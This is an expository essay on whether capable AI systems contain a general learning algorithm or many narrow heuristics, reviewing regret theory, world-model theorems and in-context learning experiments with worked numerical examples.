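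A related objection is that programmers have never found M. If one simple algorithm solved a wide variety of problems efficiently, they would presumably have discovered it by now and used it in calculators, sorting routines and image recognition. One answer is that a general algorithm may be useless without a complicated model of the world to work on. In that case, M could be short even though any system that uses it well is huge, which would explain why brains came to use M but programmers didn't find it in small programs.

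### A good prior without a guarantee

The evolution argument has a gap even if humans do run a general algorithm. Suppose an animal runs something like AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, cut down to a practical size and given a particular prior. Evolution tries out many priors, and there are plenty of simple ones to try. If one of them suits this world, evolution may well find it, and the animal will do well here without any guarantee of doing well in most other environments. A critic made this point to Kosoy. The moon landing could therefore reflect a good match between humans and our universe rather than general competence.

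Kosoy first answered that a theory on which success in this world is a coincidence has missed part of what intelligence is. The critic agreed that something needs explaining, but only the existence of a good simple prior, which is a fact about the universe that Bayesian theory does not predict. The critic saw no mystery in evolution having found one.

Kosoy also argued that simple priors often do badly. An agent whose prior takes seriously the hypothesis that lifting its left arm leads to hell will never lift the arm, and so never learn otherwise. Kosoy calls this Bayesian paranoia. Early experimenters with electricity arguably knew too little physics to be certain they would not destroy the world, but they went ahead anyway. On Kosoy's view, some optimism about the environment is part of rationality.

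The critic found that too magical because it assumes a friendly environment without saying what makes it friendly. Much of the exchange was therefore about which class of environments humans might have a guarantee for. One proposal was that the world is hard to wreck, since evolution has run for billions of years without producing a gene that ended all life. Another was that the world comes in layers, and exploring one layer safely teaches people enough to avoid the traps in the next.

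The critic's test case was nuclear war. A posterior-sampling agent that gave a 5% chance to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial would start one with 5% probability in each learning period. Kosoy thought that such an agent would probably drop this hypothesis first. If war were beneficial, the agent's peaceful starting policy would lose a great deal of value, which would count heavily against the hypothesis early on. Kosoy said this argument might be formalised, but nobody in the discussion did so.

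One of Kosoy's suggestions may help explain the leap from berries to rockets. Many laws of nature are analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region determine their values everywhere. A computer program, by contrast, can contain a clause such as "if x is greater than 1,000, do something else", which no amount of testing below 1,000 will reveal. If the world is mostly analytic, then learning how it behaves in a narrow region makes it much easier to predict elsewhere. Rockets follow the same mechanics as thrown stones, so part of the leap may be due to physics rather than to the generality of human brains.

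By the end, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Kosoy expects evolution to supply a prior that is simple, gives high probability to the actual world, and makes learning feasible. The critic expects a simple prior that works in the actual world. They still differ on whether an agent with such a prior would also do well in every world in some large class. Evidence from humans cannot settle this because it comes from only one world.

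### From a simple algorithm to a guarantee

Kosoy's 2018 argument reached a conclusion about mechanism, but the 2023 version reaches one about performance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the same comparison of berries and lions with code and rockets, where it only "hints at" an underlying frequentist guarantee, which is the worst-case kind. As Hedge shows, a weighted list of fixed rules can have a regret guarantee, so the 2023 claim can be true when View A is false. Connecting the two conclusions would require theorems that derive internal structure from low regret.

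The guarantee is also appealing as an explanation of deep learning. The same fairly simple training methods work on text, images, games and protein structures, with little tailoring to each subject. Kosoy thinks the simplest explanation is that some hypothesis class is rich enough to describe most practical problems and small enough for a feasible algorithm to learn. The classes with known efficient learning algorithms are too limited to describe most practical problems, and researchers can rule out such algorithms for some very rich classes, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time limit. The class that explains deep learning would lie somewhere in between.

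Kosoy's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well it compares with rival explanations. On the heuristics account, gradient descent could be a general way of finding narrow rules, and would then succeed in any field that supplies enough examples. In both explanations the training process is broad, but they differ on what the network learns from it.

### Napoleon and momentum

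In September 2018, Ngo publicly raised a general form of the doubt about simple cores by questioning a mindset he called "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate that followed, quotes the definition as "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum has an exact formula, mass times velocity, and physicists prove theorems about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as central to biology, but biologists can't write a short formula for it because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings.

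Ngo accepted that the breadth of human ability counts in favour of realism, but pointed out that animals can also be fit in places where they did not evolve. Rabbits thrived in Australia, for example, but their success doesn't show that fitness has a simple formula. The comparison weakens the 2018 argument, but less than it might seem to, because moving to another place with grass, soil and a mild climate is a much smaller change than going from gathering berries to writing software.

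One reader who preferred realism answered with an analogy from astronomy. Some early astronomers insisted that planets move in circles because the circle is the simplest shape, while others said that nature is too messy for any exact rule. The first group was wrong about circles but right to look for a rule, and that search led to Kepler's ellipses. The analogy is encouraging, but it relies on a case in which a rule existed. Ngo has since largely changed sides and now holds a view close to the realism of 2018. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls the principles of agency "scale-free", which would make evidence from economics, sociology and politics relevant to the technical problem of making AI safe.

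David Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism for three and a half months with Kosoy as mentor, makes a more practical objection. Matolcsi begins with the best case for studying ideal agents, using chess as the example. The minimax algorithm follows every line of play to the end and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. No computer could run it in full, but its mathematics is simple. We can predict that the chess program AlphaZero and the champion Garry Kasparov will avoid the scholar's mate, a four-move trap for beginners, without studying their neurons, because minimax would avoid it and both players are close enough to minimax.

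Matolcsi doubts that the same reasoning works for the first AI systems that could threaten humanity, and imagines them as roughly as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller together, and able to copy themselves. Napoleon pursued some goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when the evidence changed, so he approximated an ideal agent only in a weak sense. Knowing how infra-Bayesian agents differ from Bayesian ones would not have helped British generals predict his movements or helped his schoolteachers raise him to be a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi expects powerful AI to be a "heuristic kludgery-machine", as people are, but with heuristics very different from ours.

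The two comparisons lead to different conclusions because even a strong player is imperfect. Its remaining errors do not matter against a beginner's trap, but they do against an opponent who looks for them. Strong Go programs have lost to bizarre play that a perfect player would have punished.

The Napoleon comparison shows that a theory of ideal agents would be little help in forecasting one man's campaigns, but it is weaker evidence about what is inside a capable system. Napoleon may have had a general learning ability in the sense that matters here, since he learned artillery, law and politics from other people like anyone else. Calling him nothing but a kludge assumes that View B, or something near it, is true of humans. Matolcsi agrees that capable agents can in principle count as approximations of ideal ones, and doubts only that they will be close enough, soon enough, for the theory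 to matter.

### Why training might produce heuristics

Gradient descent follows the training loss, so it tends to form narrow rules that lower that loss even a little, whether or not they hold elsewhere. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues built a mathematical model on this idea, called the quantization model of scaling, to explain why a network's average loss falls smoothly as the network grows, following a power law, while particular abilities often appear abruptly.

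The model treats competence as a set of separate skills, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks acquire the skills in order of usefulness, which means by how much each one lowers the loss. Finally, the model assumes that the need for skills follows a power law, so that the kth most useful skill is needed on a share of examples proportional to

k^−(α+1)

for some positive number α. If each example depends on one skill, a network with the first n skills still fails on the examples that need any of the others. Adding up their shares gives a remaining loss proportional to roughly n^−α, which is the smooth curve that the model set out to explain.

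With α equal to 1, the first 10 skills cover about 94% of the examples and the first 100 cover about 99.4%, so having ten times as many skills reduces failures to about a tenth. With α equal to 0.1, halving the remaining loss takes about a thousand times as many skills. The total loss falls smoothly because it averages over many small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on hundreds of toy problems. In each, the network was given a string of bits and had to determine whether three particular positions held an odd number of ones. Some problems appeared far more often than others, and the networks learned the common ones first. They learned each problem rather suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. In a small language model, the researchers grouped predictions by how similarly training on them would change the weights, and found clusters that looked like separate skills,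 such as continuing a numbered sequence.

This is good evidence that a smooth loss curve does not require a single ability that improves steadily. It is much weaker evidence about what the skills are. A quantum could be a narrow rule, column addition, or even a general learning ability. A general learning ability would help on a very large share of examples, so a network should learn it early. But it would also take up many weights and might be useless until it was nearly complete, while narrow rules help immediately. The model assumes a fixed order of skills and does not predict which kind a network would learn first.

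The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information, often predict better than general statistical methods. One such rule, take-the-best, can guess which of two cities is larger. It checks clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first clue on which the cities differ. Across 20 real data sets, multiple regression fitted the known cases better (77% correct against 75%), but take-the-best predicted new cases better (71% against 68%).

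The reason is a trade-off between two kinds of error, bias and variance. Suppose a farmer wants to predict the average yield of each of ten fields and has three years of records for each. Yields in one field vary from year to year with a variance of 100, and the fields' true averages differ from one another with a variance of 16. A separate estimate for each field has an expected squared error of 100/3, or about 33. The crude rule that every field has the same average ignores the differences between fields, which adds 16 to its error, but it pools 30 records, so year-to-year variation adds only 100/30, or about 3. Its total error is about 19, which makes it more accurate than the separate estimates. With 30 years of records, the more flexible method of separate estimates is much more accurate, with an error of about 3 compared with about 16 for the crude rule.

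Gigerenzer and Brighton call a heuristic ecologically rational when it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it. Like a regret guarantee, this claim is relative to a class of environments. The calculation also shows that simple rules do best when data are scarce for the number of things to be estimated. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of data about common matters but very little about each rare one, so crude rules should have the greatest advantage in rare cases. Something must still choose the right rule for each case. If a mechanism that learns from experience chooses well in unfamiliar situations, that mechanism has some of the general ability.

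Research on training suggests that neural networks learn simple rules first. One such rule is an n-gram rule, which predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. In 2025 Aditya Varre and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that learns to predict sequences in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They proved that the gradient nearly vanishes at weights that implement n-gram rules with too short a context. Training slows there, so the loss stays nearly flat for a while, then drops as the network moves to a longer context. Their experiments showed these steps. In this setting the short-context rules were stages on the way to the correct one, so a network that uses a heuristic early in training won't necessarily keep it.

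### The cost of storing rules

A network that stores a separate rule for each context soon runs out of capacity as contexts get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible two-word contexts and 125 trillion three-word contexts, over a hundred times the number of weights in a trillion-weight network. Most of these contexts never occur, and storing rules for the common ones would handle much ordinary text. But almost every twenty-word sentence is new, and so are most questions people ask. To do well on them, a network has to treat many different contexts alike.

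The same pressure applies to combinations of subjects. Twenty languages, fifty areas of law and ten kinds of document make 10,000 combinations. A network could store a rule for each, or store 80 rules for the parts and some way to combine them. The second option takes far less storage and also covers combinations missing from the training data. It works well when the parts contribute independently and less well when they interact. Someone who asks about tax in French probably wants to know about the tax law of France, Belgium or Quebec, and separate rules for French and for tax do not contain that information.

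So the amount of storage needed counts strongly against one rule per case and favours reusable parts, which is the middle view. View A also requires that a single procedure take fewer bits than all the reusable parts together. In the earlier calculation, M became more likely to be found than the tricks once the tricks took more bits than M. If M exists, a network trained on a wide enough range of problems should eventually reach that point. Nobody knows how long M would be, or how short a set of broadly useful parts can get.

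## What theorems prove about agents with low regret

Several theorems show what an agent must have learned if it has low regret across many situations. The proofs don't depend on the agent's design or training, so the results apply equally to an animal, a trained network or a hand-written program that meets the conditions.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still dispute what it shows.

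According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed assignment of actions to states as a model, but it may give every state the same action. For example, if keeping a heater on is best in all weather, a heater stuck on counts as a model of the weather. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps "the most misleading" Wentworth had seen on any mathematics paper.

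*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader version of the good regulator theorem by changing what counts as a model. An observer can interpret a successful system as updating beliefs about its environment. The observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple machines that work without any apparent model.

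A more informative theorem must require something that a switch stuck in one position cannot do. Newer theorems require low regret across many changes to the environment or across many goals.

### Low regret under interventions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) takes the first route. It describes the environment with a causal model, which is a diagram showing which variables directly influence which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well things turned out. An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value, such as fixing it. Interventions can also be random mixtures, such as a 30% chance of one change and a 70% chance of another.

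Suppose an agent is told which intervention has happened and responds with a policy, and its regret is at most δ for every such intervention. Then anyone who knows the variables and the utility function can query the agent to reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences the utility. The reconstruction is exact if δ is 0. If δ is small, the error in each of the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

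The reconstruction relies on the points where the agent's best decision switches. Suppose an agent must decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is better by 1 if it rains, and leaving it at home is better by 1 if it stays dry. Low readings on a barometer in the hall go with rain. We want to use the agent's choices to find the chance of rain, p, when somebody pushes the needle to "low" by hand. If p is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home is better by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

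Now mix this intervention with one whose effect we know, a machine that makes it rain for certain. We tell the agent that somebody will push the needle with probability q and otherwise run the rain machine, and that it must choose before it looks at anything. Leaving the umbrella is then better by

0.4q − (1 − q) = 1.4q − 1

which is zero when q is about 0.714. A perfect agent takes the umbrella below that value and leaves it above. We see only where the switch happens, but we know that it happens where (1 − 2p)q = 1 − q. This gives 1 − 2p = 0.286/0.714 = 0.4, so p is 0.3. Pushing the needle to "high" and repeating the procedure gives 0.3 again, so the needle does not influence the rain. With the probabilities for the direct causes of utility in hand, the same method works on the causes of those causes, and so on upstream.

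An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With regret of up to 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.679 and q = 0.750, which puts our estimate of p between 0.26 and 0.33. A regret limit of 0.1 gives a range twice as wide, from 0.22 to 0.36. Neither estimate is precise enough to detect an influence that changes the chance of rain by only 0.02, so the recovered model can miss weak causal links.

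Richens and Everitt also prove a converse. Someone who has an approximate causal model and knows the intervention can work out a low-regret policy, and its regret grows in proportion to the model's errors. They illustrate this ability with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them, so good decisions depend on knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

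### What the causal theorem assumes

The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise a constant rule would be enough. It also holds only for "almost all" tasks. The exceptions involve exact coincidences. For example, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies but not its average, when only the average affects the utility. If the numbers in the model were drawn at random, such a coincidence would have zero probability.

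A stronger assumption is that the decision does not affect the environment. This holds for the umbrella decision and for most classification and prediction tasks, but not for a robot that moves objects. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the result without this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

The agent is also told about the intervention. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents have to detect changes with senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does. This argument is valid, but it applies only to agents that achieve low regret without being told about the change.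 No such agent could exist in the umbrella example, because it has to choose before it sees anything.

Records of barometer readings and rainfall show that the two are correlated, but generally not which one causes the other. The theorem therefore implies that a learner with only those records, and no further assumptions, cannot guarantee low regret under interventions on both, however many records it has. Language models are in a better position because people often write about what happens when someone intervenes.

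### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Richens and colleagues assume that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

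Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability p. The agent can choose either of two goals. The first is to step left, then press the button 100 times and have the door open on at most k of those presses. The second is to step right, then press the button 100 times and have the door open on more than k of them. The agent controls the presses but not whether the door opens, so its only real decision is the first step, which amounts to a bet on whether the door will open more than k times.

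If p is 0.3, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 29 and on "at most k" from 30 on. The midpoint of the switch, 29.5 out of 100, gives an estimate of 0.295. With only ten presses the switch comes between 2 and 3, and the estimate is 0.25. Repeating this for every state, action and next state yields a model of the whole environment. For an imperfect agent that never randomises, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

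√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.07. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate reveals an accurate model if it does so on long enough goals, since with δ = 0.9 and n = 10,001 the bound is 0.02. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, and again n = 101 and δ = 0.05, the bound is nearly five times P, so an agent can be this competent and know nothing about the event.

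The result depends on the agent pursuing goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that must be met immediately after its first action, even though its choices give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

An agent's competence at one long-term goal also reveals little about its environment. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* calculates the amount for an agent that maximises a single reward. In nearly every environment, each state has one best action, and someone who starts out knowing nothing about the environment learns log₂ m bits per state from seeing which of the m actions is best. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy reveals about a fortieth of a bit for each. An agent can do such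 a task perfectly with a table of 20 entries, which is consistent with the theorems.

The proof in *General agents contain world models* assumes an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows random choices but needs the regret bound δ to be below 1/2. The limit makes sense because an agent that knows nothing can flip a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" and win half the time. Even if the best possible agent always wins, the coin-flipper's δ is only 1/2.

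Richens and colleagues also point out that coping with new goals takes strictly less knowledge than coping with new environments. If the state includes both a needle's position and the weather, an agent that knows how the whole state changes from one moment to the next can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which one affects the other. It would need to know that if somebody started pushing the needle, because that would change the environment.

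### Average regret and the betting lemma

These results assume the agent does reasonably well on every goal in a large family. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when it does not. They trained agents on random exploration of a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and the models' mean error shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

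Nayebi (March 2026) supplies a theorem for that case. It needs only low average regret, and it permits random policies. The proof rests on a lemma about betting. An agent chooses between two bets that succeed with probabilities u and v. If it picks the worse one with probability w, its chance of success is the better bet's chance minus w times the gap. Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best achievable chance, so

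regret = w × |u − v| / max(u, v).

If an agent chooses between two bets that succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and picks the worse one with probability w, its regret is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 × w, or 0.75w. An agent with a regret of at most 0.05 therefore picks the worse bet with probability at most about 0.07, so it must be able to tell the bets apart. For bets at 0.52 and 0.48, regret is only about 0.077w, and the same limit allows w to be as high as 0.65. Flipping a coin gives a regret of about 0.038 on this pair, so meeting the limit is almost no evidence that an agent can tell these bets apart.

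Nayebi applies the lemma to the same kind of bet as in the door example, with n attempts and every possible k, and averages regret over all k and all transitions. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then at most

t/√n + (average regret)/c

plus a small term that shrinks as 1/n. The numbers c and t depend on how lopsided a bet has to be before it counts as informative. If the cut-off is 0.8 against 0.2, c is 0.75 and t is 2. With an average regret of 0.05 and 10,000 attempts, the bound is 0.02 + 0.067, or about 0.09.

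More attempts shrink the first part but not the second. Over a long series of attempts, a random guesser's regret is about 0.5 on nearly every bet, so an agent could guess at random on one transition in ten, know all the others perfectly, and still have an average regret of 0.05. No one could tell from that average which transitions the agent had failed to learn.

Nayebi also covers agents that don't see the full state, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. Such an agent has to predict what it will observe after certain actions, and the right prediction can depend on what happened earlier. For the bird in the lever box, a step on the left lever might bring seeds with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, though the box looks the same both times. If the bird's memory is also the same both times, it uses the same mix of bets, and whatever that mix is, its two regrets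 add up to 0.75, an average of 0.375. A bird with a lower average regret must have a memory that separates the two histories.

The tests must be varied for low regret to show that an agent is making predictions. If "yes" is certain to be right on 95% of the tests and certain to be wrong on the rest, an agent that always bets on "yes" has an average regret of 0.05 without predicting anything.

An agent that bets perfectly on outcomes may still be unable to answer some causal questions. Suppose that in one world a hidden coin toss decides whether a light comes on, whatever the agent does. In another, heads turns the light on if the agent takes action A, and tails turns it on if the agent takes action B. In both worlds the light comes on half the time under either action, so the agent can't tell them apart by betting on the light. The worlds differ only in whether the other action would have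 changed the result.

### Agents that have to find out where they are

An agent that is told about every change is an odd model of a general learner. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and studies an agent that knows its goal but has to work out from experience which of several environments it is in.

Suppose two environments bring the agent to the same state but require different actions there. If the agent does nearly as well as the best policy in both, its memory on arrival has to differ between them. Let ε be the value it loses compared with the best policy, ρ the smallest chance that a near-optimal policy reaches the shared state at step t, g the value lost by a wrong action there, and γ the discount factor. Then with

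η = ε / (ργᵗg)

the two distributions of memory states differ by at least 1 − 2η, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the agent always arrives at step 10, a wrong action costs 0.5, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.05, then η is about 0.11 and the difference is at least 0.78.

Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small simulated maze, where a corridor ends in a fork and the goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent isn't told which. Picking an arm at random and sticking with it succeeds half the time. An agent without memory succeeded in only 19% of episodes, because training pushed it in opposite directions at the fork and it often failed to commit to an arm before time ran out. An agent that could see its last few moves succeeded in 88%, and agents with a recurrent memory, which carries information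 forward from step to step, succeeded in 75% to 78%. An agent that had no memory but was given a label for the environment succeeded every time.

The researchers then tried to identify the environment from each agent's internal state at the fork, using a simple classifier. The classifier was at chance for every agent on the first visit. On later visits, it was 97% to 100% accurate for the agents with memory and still at chance for the one without.

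These results illustrate the idea better than they test the theorem. The theorem compares the agent with a policy that suits the environment from the start, which passes through the fork once and never comes back. It therefore requires a near-optimal agent's memories to differ on the first arrival, but here they were all alike at that point. So none of the unlabelled agents was near-optimal in the required sense, and none could have been, because the corridor gives no clue about the controls. An agent that has to explore always loses something, and the theorem applies only if that loss is small compared with the loss from a wrong action at the shared state.

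A second theorem shows that the agent's memory can be used to build an approximate model of what follows each action. It assumes that the memory is already enough to predict the value of certain "probe" goals. Each probe goal amounts to a question about the next state, so the assumption is close to the conclusion. In the maze, a small network that predicted the next state at the fork from a recurrent agent's memory was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next state. For the agent without memory, the network did no better than that guess.

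One recurrent agent also received the environment's label. The small network could predict the next state at the fork from this agent's memory without error, so the agent had all the information it needed about the fork. It still reached its goal only 78% of the time.

### From a recoverable model to a general learner

These theorems assume that an agent has low regret across a broad range of tasks, so they cannot be evidence for Kosoy's claim that capable systems have it. They do not establish whether a system meets this assumption if it does well on the tasks people usually give it but badly on many others. Regret is hard even to calculate for a language model dealing with the open world, because the calculation requires knowing the best achievable result.

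Even where the premise holds, the model that researchers recover may not exist as a separate part of the agent. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 attempts and k from 0 to 100, there are 202,000 possible bets. A table could list the right first step for each bet, and 400 more entries could give the way from each state to every other. An agent using this table would have no regret on the bets in the proof, and anyone could read the transition probabilities off its choices. Its builder might have needed a model to fill in the table, but the agent only looks things up, as Block's conversation machine does. Supporters of the heuristics account can accept all the theorems and say that real networks hold their models in a similarly scattered form.

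With 10,000 attempts, such a table needs 20 million entries, although the environment still has only 2,000 probabilities. This storage argument against the table does not rely on the regret theorems.

The critical post on the Alignment Forum objects to Richens and Everitt's title because whether a mind has a world model is a question about its internal structure, and the theorem concerns only its behaviour. The post compares the result to a classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules acts as if they were maximising some numerical utility, but not that they have the numbers in their head. Richens and colleagues accept this limit for their own theorem and don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. The title of the proceedings version of their paper, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*, uses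 "need" where the other version uses "contain", though "encode" would have been safer than either.

Nayebi's results go somewhat further inside the agent because they concern its memory, but they too constrain only what information the memory holds, not how that information is arranged. One result, called "informational modularity", shows that if the tests fall into separate blocks, such as weather and traffic, the memory has to keep the distinctions that matter in each block. The memory could still store all of these distinctions mixed together.

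A recovered model describes the environment in which the agent was competent. If somebody rewires the bird's levers, the old model is wrong, and the theorems on goals don't imply that the bird will notice. Richens and Everitt's theorem does cover changes to the environment, but it assumes that the agent has low regret under each one.

Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a few simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge to do any task in the same environment. But turning a model into a good policy can take far more computation than the agent has. For example, the rules of chess are an exact model of what every move does, yet a beginner who has learned them still plays badly. A perfect model therefore does not guarantee low regret on new goals, even in a familiar environment.

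Kosoy's version of the general-learner account also needs a worst-case guarantee. Nayebi derives predictive memory from average regret alone, and Richens and colleagues recovered accurate world models from trained agents that failed completely on some goals. Finding a world model inside a network therefore doesn't show that its regret is low throughout a broad class of environments. The theorems also don't bear on infra-Bayesian guarantees, because each defines regret relative to the best policy for a fully specified environment.

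## What each account predicts when conditions change

Both accounts allow a network to do very well on its training tasks, so comparing them requires looking at what they predict when conditions change. Both predict that performance may drop at first, and they differ mainly on what happens next.

### Failure and recovery

If the rare cases that a network gets wrong become common, both accounts predict that its error will jump. The heuristics account predicts that the error will stay high until someone trains the network further, while the general-learner account predicts that it will fall as the system gets feedback on the hard cases. Without feedback, a general learner may keep failing just as a collection of heuristics would.

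The heuristics account also predicts confident errors, because a heuristic includes no test of whether it applies. For example, the rule that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 ends in 2 would produce its answer with the same confidence for 27 + 35 in base eight, where the sum is 64. The errors should also be patchy, since whether some rule covers an input can depend on the input's wording or on how common similar inputs were in training. A network might therefore answer a question correctly and get a paraphrase of it wrong.

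A general learner should be unsure at first. Even the narrow program that has column addition built in and infers only the base starts out unsure. It can infer the base from the single example 27 + 35 = 64, because seven plus five ends in 4 only in base eight. It then also gets 26 + 34 right, without having seen a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 4. A collection of heuristics would have to recover one rule at a time, so further training on sums of numbers ending in 7 and 5 would leave it wrong on those ending in 6 and 4.

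How quickly a general learner recovers depends on the environment. Finding the base takes one example, but guessing a long password takes far more. Slow recovery therefore counts against a general learner only if much faster recovery was possible. Learning theorists measure this difficulty with the decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly how much an agent must lose to gain a given amount of information. Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to infra-Bayesian hypotheses in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, with somewhat looser bounds.

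Success on new combinations of familiar parts fits both accounts, since Sodium's heuristics hypothesis also allows for it. An occasional failure on an adversarial input also fits both, because a regret guarantee limits the total loss and can still allow a single disaster. Hedge's bound of 186 over 10,000 rounds allows about 186 mistakes even if the best rule makes none, and an attacker may be able to choose when they happen. The accounts differ on what happens after a failure is repaired. If the system is a collection of heuristics, an attacker should keep finding new gaps of much the same kind.

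### Two actions and a hundred rounds

A small example shows when training would favour a fixed rule over a learner. In each game, one of two actions, X and Y, pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.1. A game lasts 100 rounds. If X is the better action in 99% of games, the rule "always choose X" averages

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892 a round.

A learner that tries each action five times and then stays with the one that gave more reward averages 0.5 over the first 10 rounds and 0.9 over the other 90. It picks the wrong action in only about one game in 1,100. Its overall average is 0.86, so the rule does better. If X is better in only half of all games, the rule's average falls to 0.50 and the learner's stays at 0.86. The two tie when X is better in 95% of games.

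A less wasteful learner does better than this one. It starts with X and switches permanently to Y if X gives a reward fewer than three times in the first five rounds. It averages 0.893 when X is better in 99% of games, slightly more than the fixed rule, and 0.873 when X is better in half of them. The fixed rule beats it only when X is better in more than about 99.1% of games.

When X is better in 99% of the training games, though, the learner's advantage is only 0.001 a round, which puts very little pressure on the network to develop a mechanism that remembers results and acts on them. If Y then becomes the better action in every game, the fixed rule earns 0.10 and the learner 0.85. When X is better in only half the training games, the learner's advantage during training is 0.37 a round, and the pressure to develop such a mechanism is strong. The breadth of training therefore largely determines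 which kind of system it produces.

Both learners also stop exploring after their first few rounds, so they do well only in games whose payoffs stay the same. If the payoffs swap halfway through a game, the learner that explored for ten rounds averages 0.46, while a fixed rule that happened to start on the better action averages 0.50.

### How varied the training has to be

Small transformers switch between stored answers and a general procedure in much the same way. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain has ten states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A network can memorize the chains, work out from the start of a sequence which chain produced it, and use the stored probabilities. Or it can count what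 followed the current state earlier in the sequence and predict from those counts, which also works for chains it has never met. Memorizing scores better on the training chains because recognizing a known chain takes less of the sequence than estimating an unknown one.

The networks memorized when trained on fewer than about 94 chains and learned the general procedure, counting, when trained on more. But with up to roughly 7,000 chains, enough further training led them to memorize the chains and lose their ability to predict new ones. Gibson and colleagues estimate that counting lasts only above that number, where the networks can no longer store the chains reliably. The threshold of 94 chains also depends on how fast each mechanism forms. It roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the training of the counting mechanism, and it rose about tenfold when they told the network which chain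 it was seeing.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found memorizing and generalizing phases in three other kinds of task. They could predict which strategy a network would use by weighing how well each one fitted the training data against how complex it was. The two-action example counts only payoffs and leaves out complexity, which favours the fixed rule when there is one rule to store and the general procedure when there are thousands.

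Variety also depends on how much the tasks differ, not just how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 models trained on 4 to 2,048 tasks that were either similar or widely spread. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range handled new tasks within that range but did poorly outside it. In *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025), models trained on one or four environments did not adapt to new ones, and the four-environment model did considerably better in new environments early in training than at the end.

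More variety in training can limit later learning. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that agents with more varied training started each new set of tasks at close to their previous performance. But with too much variety, their success on new tasks levelled off as training continued, while they kept improving on old ones. Performance immediately after a shift and the ability to keep learning may therefore need separate tests.

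### Outside the hypothesis class

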